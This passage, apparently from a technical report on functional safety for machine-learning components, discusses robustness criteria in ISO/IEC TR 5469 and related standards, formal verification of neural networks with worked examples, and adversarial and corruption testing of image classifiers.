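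On AIST's scale, the high tier reaches only SIL 1, and the low and middle tiers are for components that need no SIL. The blade machine needs SIL 2, so its developers could apply every technique in Annex C.5 and still meet only the requirements for SIL 1. AIST does not expect anyone to assign SIL 3 or 4 directly to a learned component, and advises reconsidering the design of the whole system instead. Because TR 5469 leaves out this scale, a developer with a SIL 3 function could easily assume that the high tier was meant for it.

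Annex C.5 is also less strict than its source. AIST requires a formal guarantee in the top tier, whereas the annex calls for "some forms of numerical or formal analysis". A developer who tests a network on many noisy images has done a numerical analysis but has no guarantee. AIST also described methods for calculating a safe radius as still in the research stage and hoped that developers could use them in this tier in the future, but the annex lists the safe radius among the "technologies known" without that caveat.

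The annex leaves out bounds on the *generalization error*, a technique that AIST considered for the top tier. The generalization error is the expected rate of wrong answers over all inputs, not just those in a particular data set. A bound guarantees, with a stated probability, that this rate is below a given value. AIST found the estimates not very accurate yet. Still, such a bound is closer to a SIL target than a safe radius is, because SIL targets are also about how often something fails.

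TR 5469 cites the second English edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, which was already out of date when the report appeared. The guideline's project page lists a third English edition from January 2023 and a fourth Japanese edition from 12 December 2023, less than a month before TR 5469 came out. The page also announces an English translation of the fourth edition but gives no date.

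The fourth edition of AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023) lists fourteen internal qualities for a learned component, up from nine in the second edition. Stability is still one of them, with its own requirements for each level. A separate AIST guideline, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), covers generative AI.

### Coverage, which assessors can count

Annex C contains one criterion that an assessor can check by counting. For middle requirements, the test data for important risk factors should in principle reach *pair-wise coverage*. Developers list the attributes that matter for a risk and the values each can take, then make sure that every pair of values from two different attributes appears in at least one test case.

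Suppose the attributes for the blade machine are lighting, clothing, distance and the condition of the lens, with three values each. This gives 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones cover every pair of values. For high requirements, the developers decide how much coverage to require, based on the system's use and the severity of the risk. For example, they might require every combination of values from any three attributes.

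Pair-wise coverage shows that the test images exist, but not that the network handles them correctly. It also depends on the list of attributes. If the list omits gloves, the test data can reach full pair-wise coverage without any pictures of gloves.

Researchers have also looked for a replacement for the statement coverage that IEC 61508-3 uses for ordinary software. One candidate is *neuron coverage*, which measures how much of a network the tests activate. AIST recommends analysing it where possible, but reports experiments that cast doubt on it. Accuracy can be high when neuron coverage is low, and the reverse. Neuron coverage correlates only weakly with resistance to adversarial examples, and it correlates more with a model's capacity than with its defects. Developers therefore can't rely on it as programmers rely on 100% branch coverage.

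### Related documents on robustness, classification and quality

For robustness, TR 5469 also refers to the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. The first part, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, divides robustness assessment into three categories, shown here with examples from the blade machine:

- *Statistical* assessment measures performance on a set of data. The developers might calculate recall on 10,000 images with a smeared lens, together with a confidence interval.
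- *Formal* assessment proves that a property holds for every input in a defined region. The developers might prove that no change in brightness of up to 2% makes the network overlook the person in a given image.
- *Empirical* assessment relies on trials and expert judgement. The developers might ask people in different clothes to walk up to the machine and have specialists review what happens.

These categories complement one another. A proof covers every input in its region, but that region may be tiny compared with the changes that occur in a factory. Statistics can cover the full range of conditions, but only with a certain probability and only if the test data resemble those conditions. A trial can reveal a problem that nobody thought to include in a data set or a proof.

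The second part of the series is a full International Standard on formal methods. Its catalogue entry, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), describes a methodology for selecting, applying and managing these methods but mentions no minimum radius. A third part covers statistical methods.

ISO/IEC TS 4213, first published in 2022, specifies how to measure performance in *classification*, the task of sorting inputs into categories such as "person" and "nobody". It aims to ensure that developers who report recall mean the same thing, which helps an assessor compare two person detectors. The specification is less useful for the warehouse robot, whose network produces distances instead of categories.

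ISO/IEC 25059, first published in 2023, extends the general software quality model in ISO/IEC 25010 to AI systems. It adds characteristics such as robustness, transparency and the ability of users to control the system. Developers and customers can use it to agree on what to consider, but it does not specify how much robustness is enough. It also may not match other lists of qualities. The fourth edition of AIST's guideline treats ISO/IEC 25010 as partly applicable to machine learning, but finds no clear correspondence between that standard's qualities and its own.

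### Who should set the thresholds

TR 5469 leaves thresholds open for good reasons. It is a *horizontal* document, meaning it applies across industries, and clause 5.2 notes that the functionality of a safety function depends strongly on its use.

For example, the recall a person detector needs depends on how often people approach the blade, so no single figure would suit every factory. Suppose people approach ten times an hour, nothing else protects them, and every missed approach counts as a dangerous failure. SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so the network has to miss fewer than one approach in ten million. If people approach only once a day, the limit is about one in 42,000.

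The fourth edition of AIST's guideline similarly describes its text as general. AIST expects users to select from it, make it specific and write separate guidelines for their own fields.

But IEC 61508 is horizontal too, and it sets numerical targets for every SIL. It can do this because a rate of dangerous failures per hour means the same thing for a press as for a train. TR 5469 uses these targets to some extent. Under clause 9.4.3, developers calculate the size of a test database for human detection from target failure rates and confidence intervals. Under clause 9.5, they use the goals for the whole system to derive acceptable failure rates for functions they can't prove correct. Neither clause contains a formula, but the SIL and the pattern of use are enough to work out a rough figure for recall.

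Robustness has no common unit of this kind. Developers might measure a safe radius in steps of brightness for a camera, but in millimetres per second for a vibration sensor. Even when two cameras share a unit, developers need to know how often and in what way real images change by that amount before they can convert a radius into failures per hour. They therefore can't derive a robustness threshold from the SIL alone.

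When a document names a metric but sets no threshold, an assessor has no figure to check the result against. Suppose two manufacturers of similar warehouse robots evaluate the maximum safe radius, both using a technique from the highest tier of Annex C.5, and one gets a result ten times larger than the other. The assessor can confirm that both evaluations took place but has no basis for rejecting the robot with the smaller radius. TS 22440-1 could make the evaluation mandatory, but that alone would not supply a threshold.

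Under TR 5469, the second manufacturer arguably still has to explain why its radius is large enough, because the assessor judges the overall acceptance argument. This helps if the assessor knows enough to dispute the explanation, but two competent assessors could still reach different verdicts on the same robot.

AIST's requirements for model correctness are a partial remedy. From the middle tier upwards, developers have to choose and explain their validation criteria, such as accuracy and its threshold, before validation begins. As with stopping criteria, an assessor can check when they made that choice, but a team can still set a low threshold at the start.

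Some of the missing numbers do not depend on the application. A horizontal specification could fix the confidence level for statistical claims and require developers to calculate the necessary recall from the SIL and the frequency of use. Thresholds for dirt, glare or fog are better left to product standards or law, because their drafters can find out how often a particular kind of machine encounters these conditions.

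## Evidence from proof: formal verification of neural networks

In *formal verification*, engineers treat a trained neural network as a fixed mathematical function and use a software tool to prove that it has a certain property. The proof can cover every input in a region, while tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. IEC 61508-3 already lists formal proof among its techniques for ordinary software.

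### Local robustness and the maximum safe radius

The property they most often try to prove is *local robustness*. If f(x) is the network's decision for an input x, the network is locally robust at x with radius r when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for a distance measure, which the developers have to choose. Under the *maximum norm*, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value, so a radius of 0.01 lets every pixel change at once by up to 1% of the brightness range. *Euclidean distance* is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a given radius allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many. The *maximum safe radius* at x is how far r can grow before some input in the region gets a different decision.

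This definition does not require the decision to be correct. If the blade machine's network overlooks a person in one image, a proof of local robustness around that image shows that it also overlooks the person in all similar images. Developers therefore have to check the decision at x against a correct label before relying on a proof around x.

### An example with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show how such proofs work and why they can fail. It consists of *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0:

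h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.7

The output is safe if y is above 0. At the input (0.5, 0.2), h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0.7, so y is 0.3. The developers want to prove that y stays above 0 when each input moves by up to 0.1.

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates lower and upper bounds for each neuron in turn. Here x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. This puts h₁ between 0.1 and 0.5, and h₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. The lower bound on y is then 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.7 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.7. Since this range includes negative values, the calculation does not rule out a negative y.

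In fact, the network is safe. The interval method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but these can't occur together, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.6. Both neurons stay positive throughout the region, so the formula simplifies to y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.7 = 0.7 − 2x₂. The true range of y is 0.1 to 0.5.

For a radius r, the interval method gives a lowest y of 0.3 − 4r, which is positive only for radii below 0.075. The true lowest value is 0.3 − 2r, so the maximum safe radius is 0.15. A manufacturer could therefore double the radius it reports by switching to a better verification tool, without changing the network. An assessor who compares the radii of two products has to know how each manufacturer calculated its radius.

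The simplified formula also shows that a single radius doesn't identify which input changes are dangerous. If x₂ stays at 0.2, x₁ can change by any amount without making the output unsafe, so only a rise in x₂ is dangerous. The maximum safe radius depends on the worst direction of change, which may never occur in the factory.

### Incomplete methods, complete methods and their cost

Interval arithmetic is the crudest form of *bound propagation*, in which a tool passes upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. Better versions track how each neuron depends on the inputs. On the small network, at a radius of 0.1, they derive the formula 0.7 − 2x₂ and complete the proof.

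Bound propagation tools have more difficulty when a neuron can be either positive or zero within the region. At a radius of 0.2, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so the tool has to enclose h₁ between straight lines. If it uses h₁ ≥ 0 as the lower line, the lower limit on y is −0.4. If it uses h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, the limit is −0.1. Some tools search for the line that gives the tightest limit, but here even the best line gives a negative one, which does not by itself establish that an unsafe input exists. Bound propagation is therefore *incomplete*, meaning that it can end without an answer, but it is fast and any proof it gives is valid.

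A *complete* method will always prove or disprove a property, given enough time and memory. One such method is constraint solving, which searches for a counterexample, an input in the region for which y is 0 or less. The solver splits each undecided ReLU into two cases. In the case where h₁ is positive, the condition becomes 0.7 − 2x₂ ≤ 0, which the input (0.5, 0.4) satisfies, giving y = −0.1. Anyone can check this by running the network. If the solver had found no solution in either case, it would have proved the property.

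The other main option is *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into parts and applies a fast method to each. With the original radius of 0.1 and interval arithmetic again, halving the range of x₁ raises the lowest y from −0.1 to 0, which is still not enough. Splitting it into quarters raises the lowest y to 0.05, which completes the proof. If the tool halves the range of x₂ instead, the lowest y stays at −0.1 in the half that contains 0.3. Much of the engineering in modern verification tools goes into choosing good splits.

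Tools for image networks often split on whether a neuron's output is positive or zero, because images have far too many pixels to split on pixel values. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Good tools avoid checking most of these cases individually by ruling out large groups at once.

In general, exact verification of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but nobody has an efficient method for finding one whenever one exists, and such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems. The result does not prove that the hardest cases need exponential time or predict how long a tool will take on a particular network.

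The proof of this result encodes logic problems as networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems built in this way from 3-SAT. The task in a 3-SAT problem is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. If true is 1 and false is 0, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. Other neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. Finding an input that sets all the clause neurons to 0 is then the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

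### Randomized smoothing

For networks that are too large for these methods, *randomized smoothing* offers a different kind of certificate. Developers add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, run the network on each copy and take the most common answer as the decision. If the network gives this answer on a noisy copy with probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, the decision stays the same for every input within Euclidean distance

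R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. The formula does not depend on the size or structure of the network.

The certificate is statistical because nobody knows p exactly. If developers test 688 noisy copies and the network gives the same answer on all of them, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The number of copies needed rises quickly with the radius. To certify a radius of 1 with the same noise, they need a p of about 0.99997, which takes roughly 218,000 copies that all produce the same answer. More noise also increases the radius, but it hides details that the network may need to recognise a person.

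A radius of 0.58 is also too small to cover some slight changes to an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and brightening all of them by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 produces a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. The certificate applies only to the smoothed decision, so the blade machine would have to average over many noisy copies of every camera image while it is running and still stop the blade within one second.

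### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, divides formal verification into three steps. Engineers first build a mathematical model of all the system's possible behaviours, then define a requirement mathematically, then apply a formal method to check whether the system meets it. The result can be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

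The requirement can concern any of four properties. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

| Property | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs vary over a domain | The person detector keeps its decision under any brightness change of up to 2% |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when inputs change | Dirt on the lens changes the warehouse robot's distance estimate by less than 5 cm |
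| Relevance | Which inputs have most influence on the output | The decision to stop the blade depends mainly on the pixels that show the person |
| Reachability | Whether the system can reach a set of states, given a model of its environment | The robot never gets closer than 20 cm to a wall |

Local robustness is a stability property. Developers can state it in closed form ("is the variation under this threshold?") or in open form ("what is the largest stable domain?"). The open form leads to the maximum safe radius. Sensitivity suits networks that output a quantity, such as the robot's depth network.

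Relevance is poorly suited to proof. ISO/IEC (2023) acknowledge that two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable, so experts may disagree about the result. The standard recommends agreeing in advance how to settle such disputes and gives voting as an example.

For stability, the standard requires developers to specify the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property they expect. If they compare two networks, both must perform the same task, and the criterion must cover the same domain and prove the same objective. These rules help the assessor decide whether comparing the two warehouse robots' safe radii is fair, but the stability requirements don't set a minimum value.

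The standard also requires developers to describe the domain through clearly defined attributes. For face capture, its example is faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. A test team can select images by these attributes, but a solver can't use "70% of the face is visible" until somebody expresses it as constraints on pixel values. The original project proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, listed this among the questions engineers have to answer: which property do they want, and how do they translate it into terms that formal methods can prove?

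The choice of method depends mainly on the network and the property:

- For *piecewise linear* networks, which include ReLU networks, ISO/IEC list solvers, optimisation methods and bound propagation.
- Engineers can translate *binarized* networks, in which neurons have only two possible outputs, exactly into a logical formula and give it to a solver.
- *Recurrent* networks, which keep an internal state from one input to the next, may need a simpler substitute model. A proof about the substitute is only as good as its match with the network.
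- *Transformers*, the architecture behind language models and many recent vision systems, are hard because their attention layers multiply parts of the input with one another.
- For reachability, the method also depends on whether the environment is predictable. If it is, the result is a yes or no. If it involves chance, the result is a probability.

Clause 7 covers robustness work at every stage from design to operation. During design and development, this work covers the features a network recognises and how well the network separates the classes. During verification and validation, it covers parts of the input domain and the effect of perturbations. Later subclauses cover deployment and changes in robustness during operation. As IEC 61508 defines the terms, nearly all of this is verification, so developers still have to validate the finished machine.

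### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known success of formal verification for neural networks is the verification of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

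Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property is much stronger than local robustness around a test case, because it covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition gave tools 116 seconds for each proof.

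Engineers can specify such properties because each input has a physical meaning. They can write "straight ahead" as a range of angles, but there is no equivalent for the blade machine's camera images. The introduction to TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) makes a similar distinction. Developers can demonstrate that a model meets functional safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the behaviour, but this is hard without one.

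Even for ACAS Xu, proving the ten properties does not prove that aircraft won't collide. A network could satisfy the property about aircraft straight ahead by always advising a left turn, including when that leads to a collision. To rule this out, developers need to prove a reachability property, which requires a model of how both aircraft move and how quickly they follow the advice. The proof applies to real aircraft only if they behave as the model predicts.

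### The 2026 verification competition

Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verification tools by running them on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In July 2026, the competition had eleven teams with 13 tools, and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. The total time limit was 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes per problem.

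| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

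The largest of these networks are big enough for practical image recognition, but size alone indicates little about how difficult a problem is. Some VGGNet-16 problems change only a single pixel, and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because that benchmark's organisers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. Several benchmarks also leave out problems that simple methods can solve, so the share of competition problems a tool solves would be a poor estimate of its performance on a manufacturer's network.

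Six image classifiers behind one of the new benchmarks give a better indication. Their developers used *certified training*, which rewards a network for being easy to verify. They then ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves local robustness. The radius is the permitted change in each pixel value.

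| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

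The tool reached a verdict on about 95% of the 60,000 problems across all six networks. Ladner and colleagues include the benchmark proposer's warning that computing time is becoming a major bottleneck. The result for the wide network in the second row supports this warning, since the tool left one in seven of its problems unsolved.

For safety, however, the networks are the larger problem. The first network classified 8,354 images correctly. The tool proved robustness for 6,604 and ran out of time on 658. That leaves at least 1,092 correctly classified images for which the tool found a change of at most 2/255 per pixel that made the network wrong. A faster tool wouldn't help with any of these. At 8/255, still only about 3% of the brightness range, the same kind of network classified 57% of images correctly and was provably robust on 35%.

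These are research benchmarks with ten or 200 object classes, and detecting whether a person is present may be easier. Still, the blade machine's SIL 2 target required it to miss fewer than one approach in ten million if people approach ten times an hour. Its developers would have to explain what happens on every image their proofs don't cover.

### Errors in the tools

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample. If a tool reports that a property holds, an assessor can't confirm the result by running the network on a few inputs, but can run other tools or examine how this one works. Two benchmarks in the competition address this problem. One consists of the 3-SAT networks, for which the organisers know the right answer in advance. The other contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that common search methods have difficulty finding, so that false proofs can be detected.

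Verification tools sometimes give wrong answers. Agate's developer reported that a late bug made the tool produce invalid counterexamples, which contributed to its last-place finish. SobolBox reports a property as proved when a search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", so in functional safety terms they are test results rather than proofs.

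The competition's scoring allows for this. A correct answer scores 10 points, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being wrong is below one in 16. That threshold may be fine for a competition, but an assessor would want a far lower error rate from a tool that supplies evidence for an emergency stop.

Vibecheck took second place. Its developers created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Usage levels B1 and B2 are for AI tools, but Vibecheck contains no AI when it runs. A manufacturer that relied on it would be checking its network with a tool that an AI system wrote, which is one step removed from using an AI tool. The competition results give some confidence in such a tool, but they don't replace the evidence that functional safety standards require for development tools.

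### Rounding errors in deployed arithmetic

Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Suppose the factory's chip stores the small network's numbers in sixteenths, so that the constant 0.7 becomes 0.6875. The maximum safe radius then falls from 0.15 to about 0.144. A proof that a radius of 0.149 is safe would be correct for the network with exact numbers but not for the version running on the chip.

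Rounding has also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to stay exactly within the permitted region and recalculated every output with the same software version. Ladner and colleagues say this makes results reproducible but concede that it still gives no verdict that holds for every implementation.

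Developers can reduce the problem by using a tool that accounts for rounding, as the third-place tool, PyRAT, does when it runs on an ordinary processor. They can also verify the rounded network they will install, or require a margin, for example that y stays above 0.05. The draft of Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), recommends statistical tests of any change in arithmetic at deployment, including a change in the order of calculations. It refers to clause 7.4 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 for details of these transformations.

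### Pixels, people and whole systems

A proof of local robustness covers only the images that developers chose and variations within a distance they chose. It doesn't cover all pedestrians, or even the same pedestrian a moment later. When a worker in a light coat moves 10 cm to the left, some pixels change from dark floor to light coat, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8. That change is more than 70 times as large as 2/255, so a proof with that radius around the first image doesn't cover the new one, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

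This also limits a University of York project's proposal to use verified regions at run time. The machine would check whether each new input lies in a region covered by a proof, and could react cautiously if it does not. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, proofs can cover much of the input space. With camera images, almost every new frame would fall outside the verified regions, so the blade would hardly ever run.

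Annex A of TR 5469 is therefore right to consider formal proof hardly possible for a whole AI application, at least if the application uses a camera. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues named two obstacles for such systems: the specification is difficult to express as constraints on the input, and the networks can have millions of neurons. Tools can now handle larger networks, but faster computers don't help developers define a person in terms of pixels, so the specification is harder to improve.

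Researchers have responded by verifying networks against physical changes. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the perturbation is a camera movement, and the tool must prove that the network still recognises an object from every position in a small range. This is much closer to what happens on a vibrating machine. So far, however, the ranges are tiny, for instance 0.01 mm of movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. The benchmark also describes each range by the lowest and highest value of every pixel, and these bounds include many images that no camera movement could produce. The proof must cover those images too, so it can fail even when the network handles every real movement correctly.

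Other benchmarks put a second network in front of the one under test. This *generative* network turns a few numbers into an image. In one case, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control its surroundings, and the property is that the network under test estimates the distance correctly from the image. With only five inputs, developers can state a requirement in metres instead of pixels. They could try the same for people near a blade, but the proof would cover only people that the generative network can generate. If its training images contained no dark coats, the proof might not cover people wearing them, and the developers would need tests on real images to discover the gap.

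The remaining approach is to prove *global* properties, which hold for every possible input or system state. One benchmark, cersyve, tests this on controllers for systems with two to six state variables. Its networks include a model of how the system moves, and the verification tool has to prove that the system stays safe when it starts from any safe state. This is close to what a safety assessor wants to know, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and none processes images.

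In the blade machine, developers can formally verify the ordinary code that turns the network's decision into a stop signal. For the person detector, they can use local proofs to compare versions of the network and find weak spots, but they need other evidence for the failure rate, because a local proof's radius can't be converted into a failure rate without data on how images vary in service.

The network that monitors the brake at usage level A2 is a better candidate, because its inputs are sensor readings with known physical limits. The aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with similar networks, which estimate how long a component will last. One property to verify is that the estimate changes in the expected direction when a reading rises or falls by 5% to 20%. The developers of the brake monitor could try to prove that, over the whole range of normal temperatures, a longer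 stopping time never leads to a lower estimate of wear. A mechanic could judge whether that requirement is right.

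## Evidence from attack and corruption tests

When a verification tool gives no conclusive result, a test can sometimes show that a network can fail, since one wrong answer is enough to prove it. *Attack tests* search for the worst change to an image within fixed limits. *Corruption tests* apply changes such as fog, blur or noise without looking for the worst one.

### How testers measure robust accuracy

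*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports the two usual scores. *Clean accuracy* is the share of correct answers on the original test images, and *robust accuracy* is the share on adversarial examples made from them. Testers fix the set of allowed changes, for instance up to 8/255 per pixel value, and then search it for a change that makes the network misclassify the image. An image counts as robust if the network classifies the original correctly and the search finds no such change.

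Most searches use the *gradient*, which shows how a tiny change to each input affects the network's error. In *gradient ascent*, the tester shifts the inputs in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the inputs within the allowed set.

The small network from the previous section is safe when y is above 0, and y is 0.3 at the input (0.5, 0.2). Near this input, changing x₁ does not affect y, while raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers y by 0.02. The search therefore raises x₂ by the full amount allowed. If that amount is 0.1, y falls to 0.1 and the input passes, but if it is 0.2, y falls to −0.1 and the input fails.

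### Why the result is only an upper bound

An attack can miss an input that makes the model fail, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured value but not higher.

Suppose the developers of the small network round every input to the nearest 0.1. Raising x₂ from 0.20 to 0.21 then has no effect on y. The gradient is zero, so the search never leaves its starting point. The developers would report that no change of up to 0.2 makes y negative, although x₂ = 0.4 still does, and a search that doesn't rely on the gradient could find it.

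Published defences have had similar problems. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended networks, was created because researchers often could not tell which defences worked and which only led to overestimates of robustness. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which does not use gradients. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies of only 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% under AutoAttack on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes.

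AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. One defence presented at a leading conference in 2021 scored 71.28%, but its score fell to 64.20% when testers attacked it with adversarial examples made for the network it was based on. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after a longer search for adversarial examples. A 2024 entry would lead the list with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. RobustBench therefore publishes the lowest known score next to the AutoAttack score.

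An assessor can request checks for some warning signs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, compares attacks that use the network's internals with attacks that use only its outputs. If the output-only attacks work better, the gradients are probably misleading, as in the rounding example.

The upper bound from an attack test is most informative alongside a proof, which gives a lower bound. One network on the CIFAR-10 list has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and classifies 32.64% of images correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. This estimate is precise, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is too few for it to be worth using.

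### Current scores

The table shows some of the best published results. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data set and allowed change per pixel value | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top leaderboard entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top leaderboard entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
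| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top leaderboard entry | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench. The fourth row's figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended networks with ordinary ones. AdvXL comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The leaderboards have changed little recently, and RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, according to Bunzel.

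These scores apply only to the type and size of change that the testers allowed. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network to resist small changes to every pixel value, and it also kept 70.4% accuracy when they limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images to 2. It kept only 46.7% when they instead limited the sum of all changes. An assessor therefore learns little from a manufacturer's claim of "71% robust" if the manufacturer doesn't name the limit.

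Robust accuracy measures performance under worst-case changes, so it doesn't give a failure rate in service. The top CIFAR-10 entry fails on 26% of images when someone searches for the worst change to each one. Its failure rate may be different in service, where nobody is choosing the changes.

### Adversarial training and its cost

*Adversarial training* is the main method behind these scores. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce its loss L on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst allowed version of each image, which Wang and colleagues write as

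min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is a training image, y is its label, f is the network, δ is the change to the image and ε is the maximum size of that change. The inner part is an attack that searches for δ, and the outer part is ordinary training on the changed images. Because every training step includes this search, training can take 3 to 30 times as long as usual. AdvXL saves time by starting with small images and weak attacks and using full-size images and stronger attacks only at the end.

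Defences also usually reduce accuracy on clean images. Papers on defences rarely report the same network's accuracy without the defence, so Bunzel looked it up. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The average loss was 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points for CIFAR-100, counting only exact matches of architecture. Across Bunzel's four test settings, only two defended networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

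Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis that finds it inherent, as well as work claiming to reconcile robustness with accuracy. There is some reason for hope, because the mean clean accuracy of new defended ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. AdvXL reaches 83.9%, slightly above the median of 82.60% for the ordinary ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison, although the best of these reaches 91.00%. But AdvXL's largest network has a billion parameters, and its training set has more than a billion images. Few makers of industrial machines could afford to train at that scale, and they don't have nearly as many images of people near blades.

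### Fog, blur and noise

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual starting point for testing robustness to natural changes in images. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five strengths each, for 75 corruptions in total. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10 with its own set. The score is an average over all corruptions, so it measures how well a network handles typical corrupted images, not the worst one.

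RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10-C include networks with and without adversarial training:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255, no extra data | 85.29% | 76.37% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255, with extra data | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| Top entry, an ensemble of pruned networks | 96.56% | 92.78% |

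Without extra data, adversarial training raises accuracy on corrupted images by about 3 points but lowers it on clean images by more than 9. The top entry scores much higher on both.

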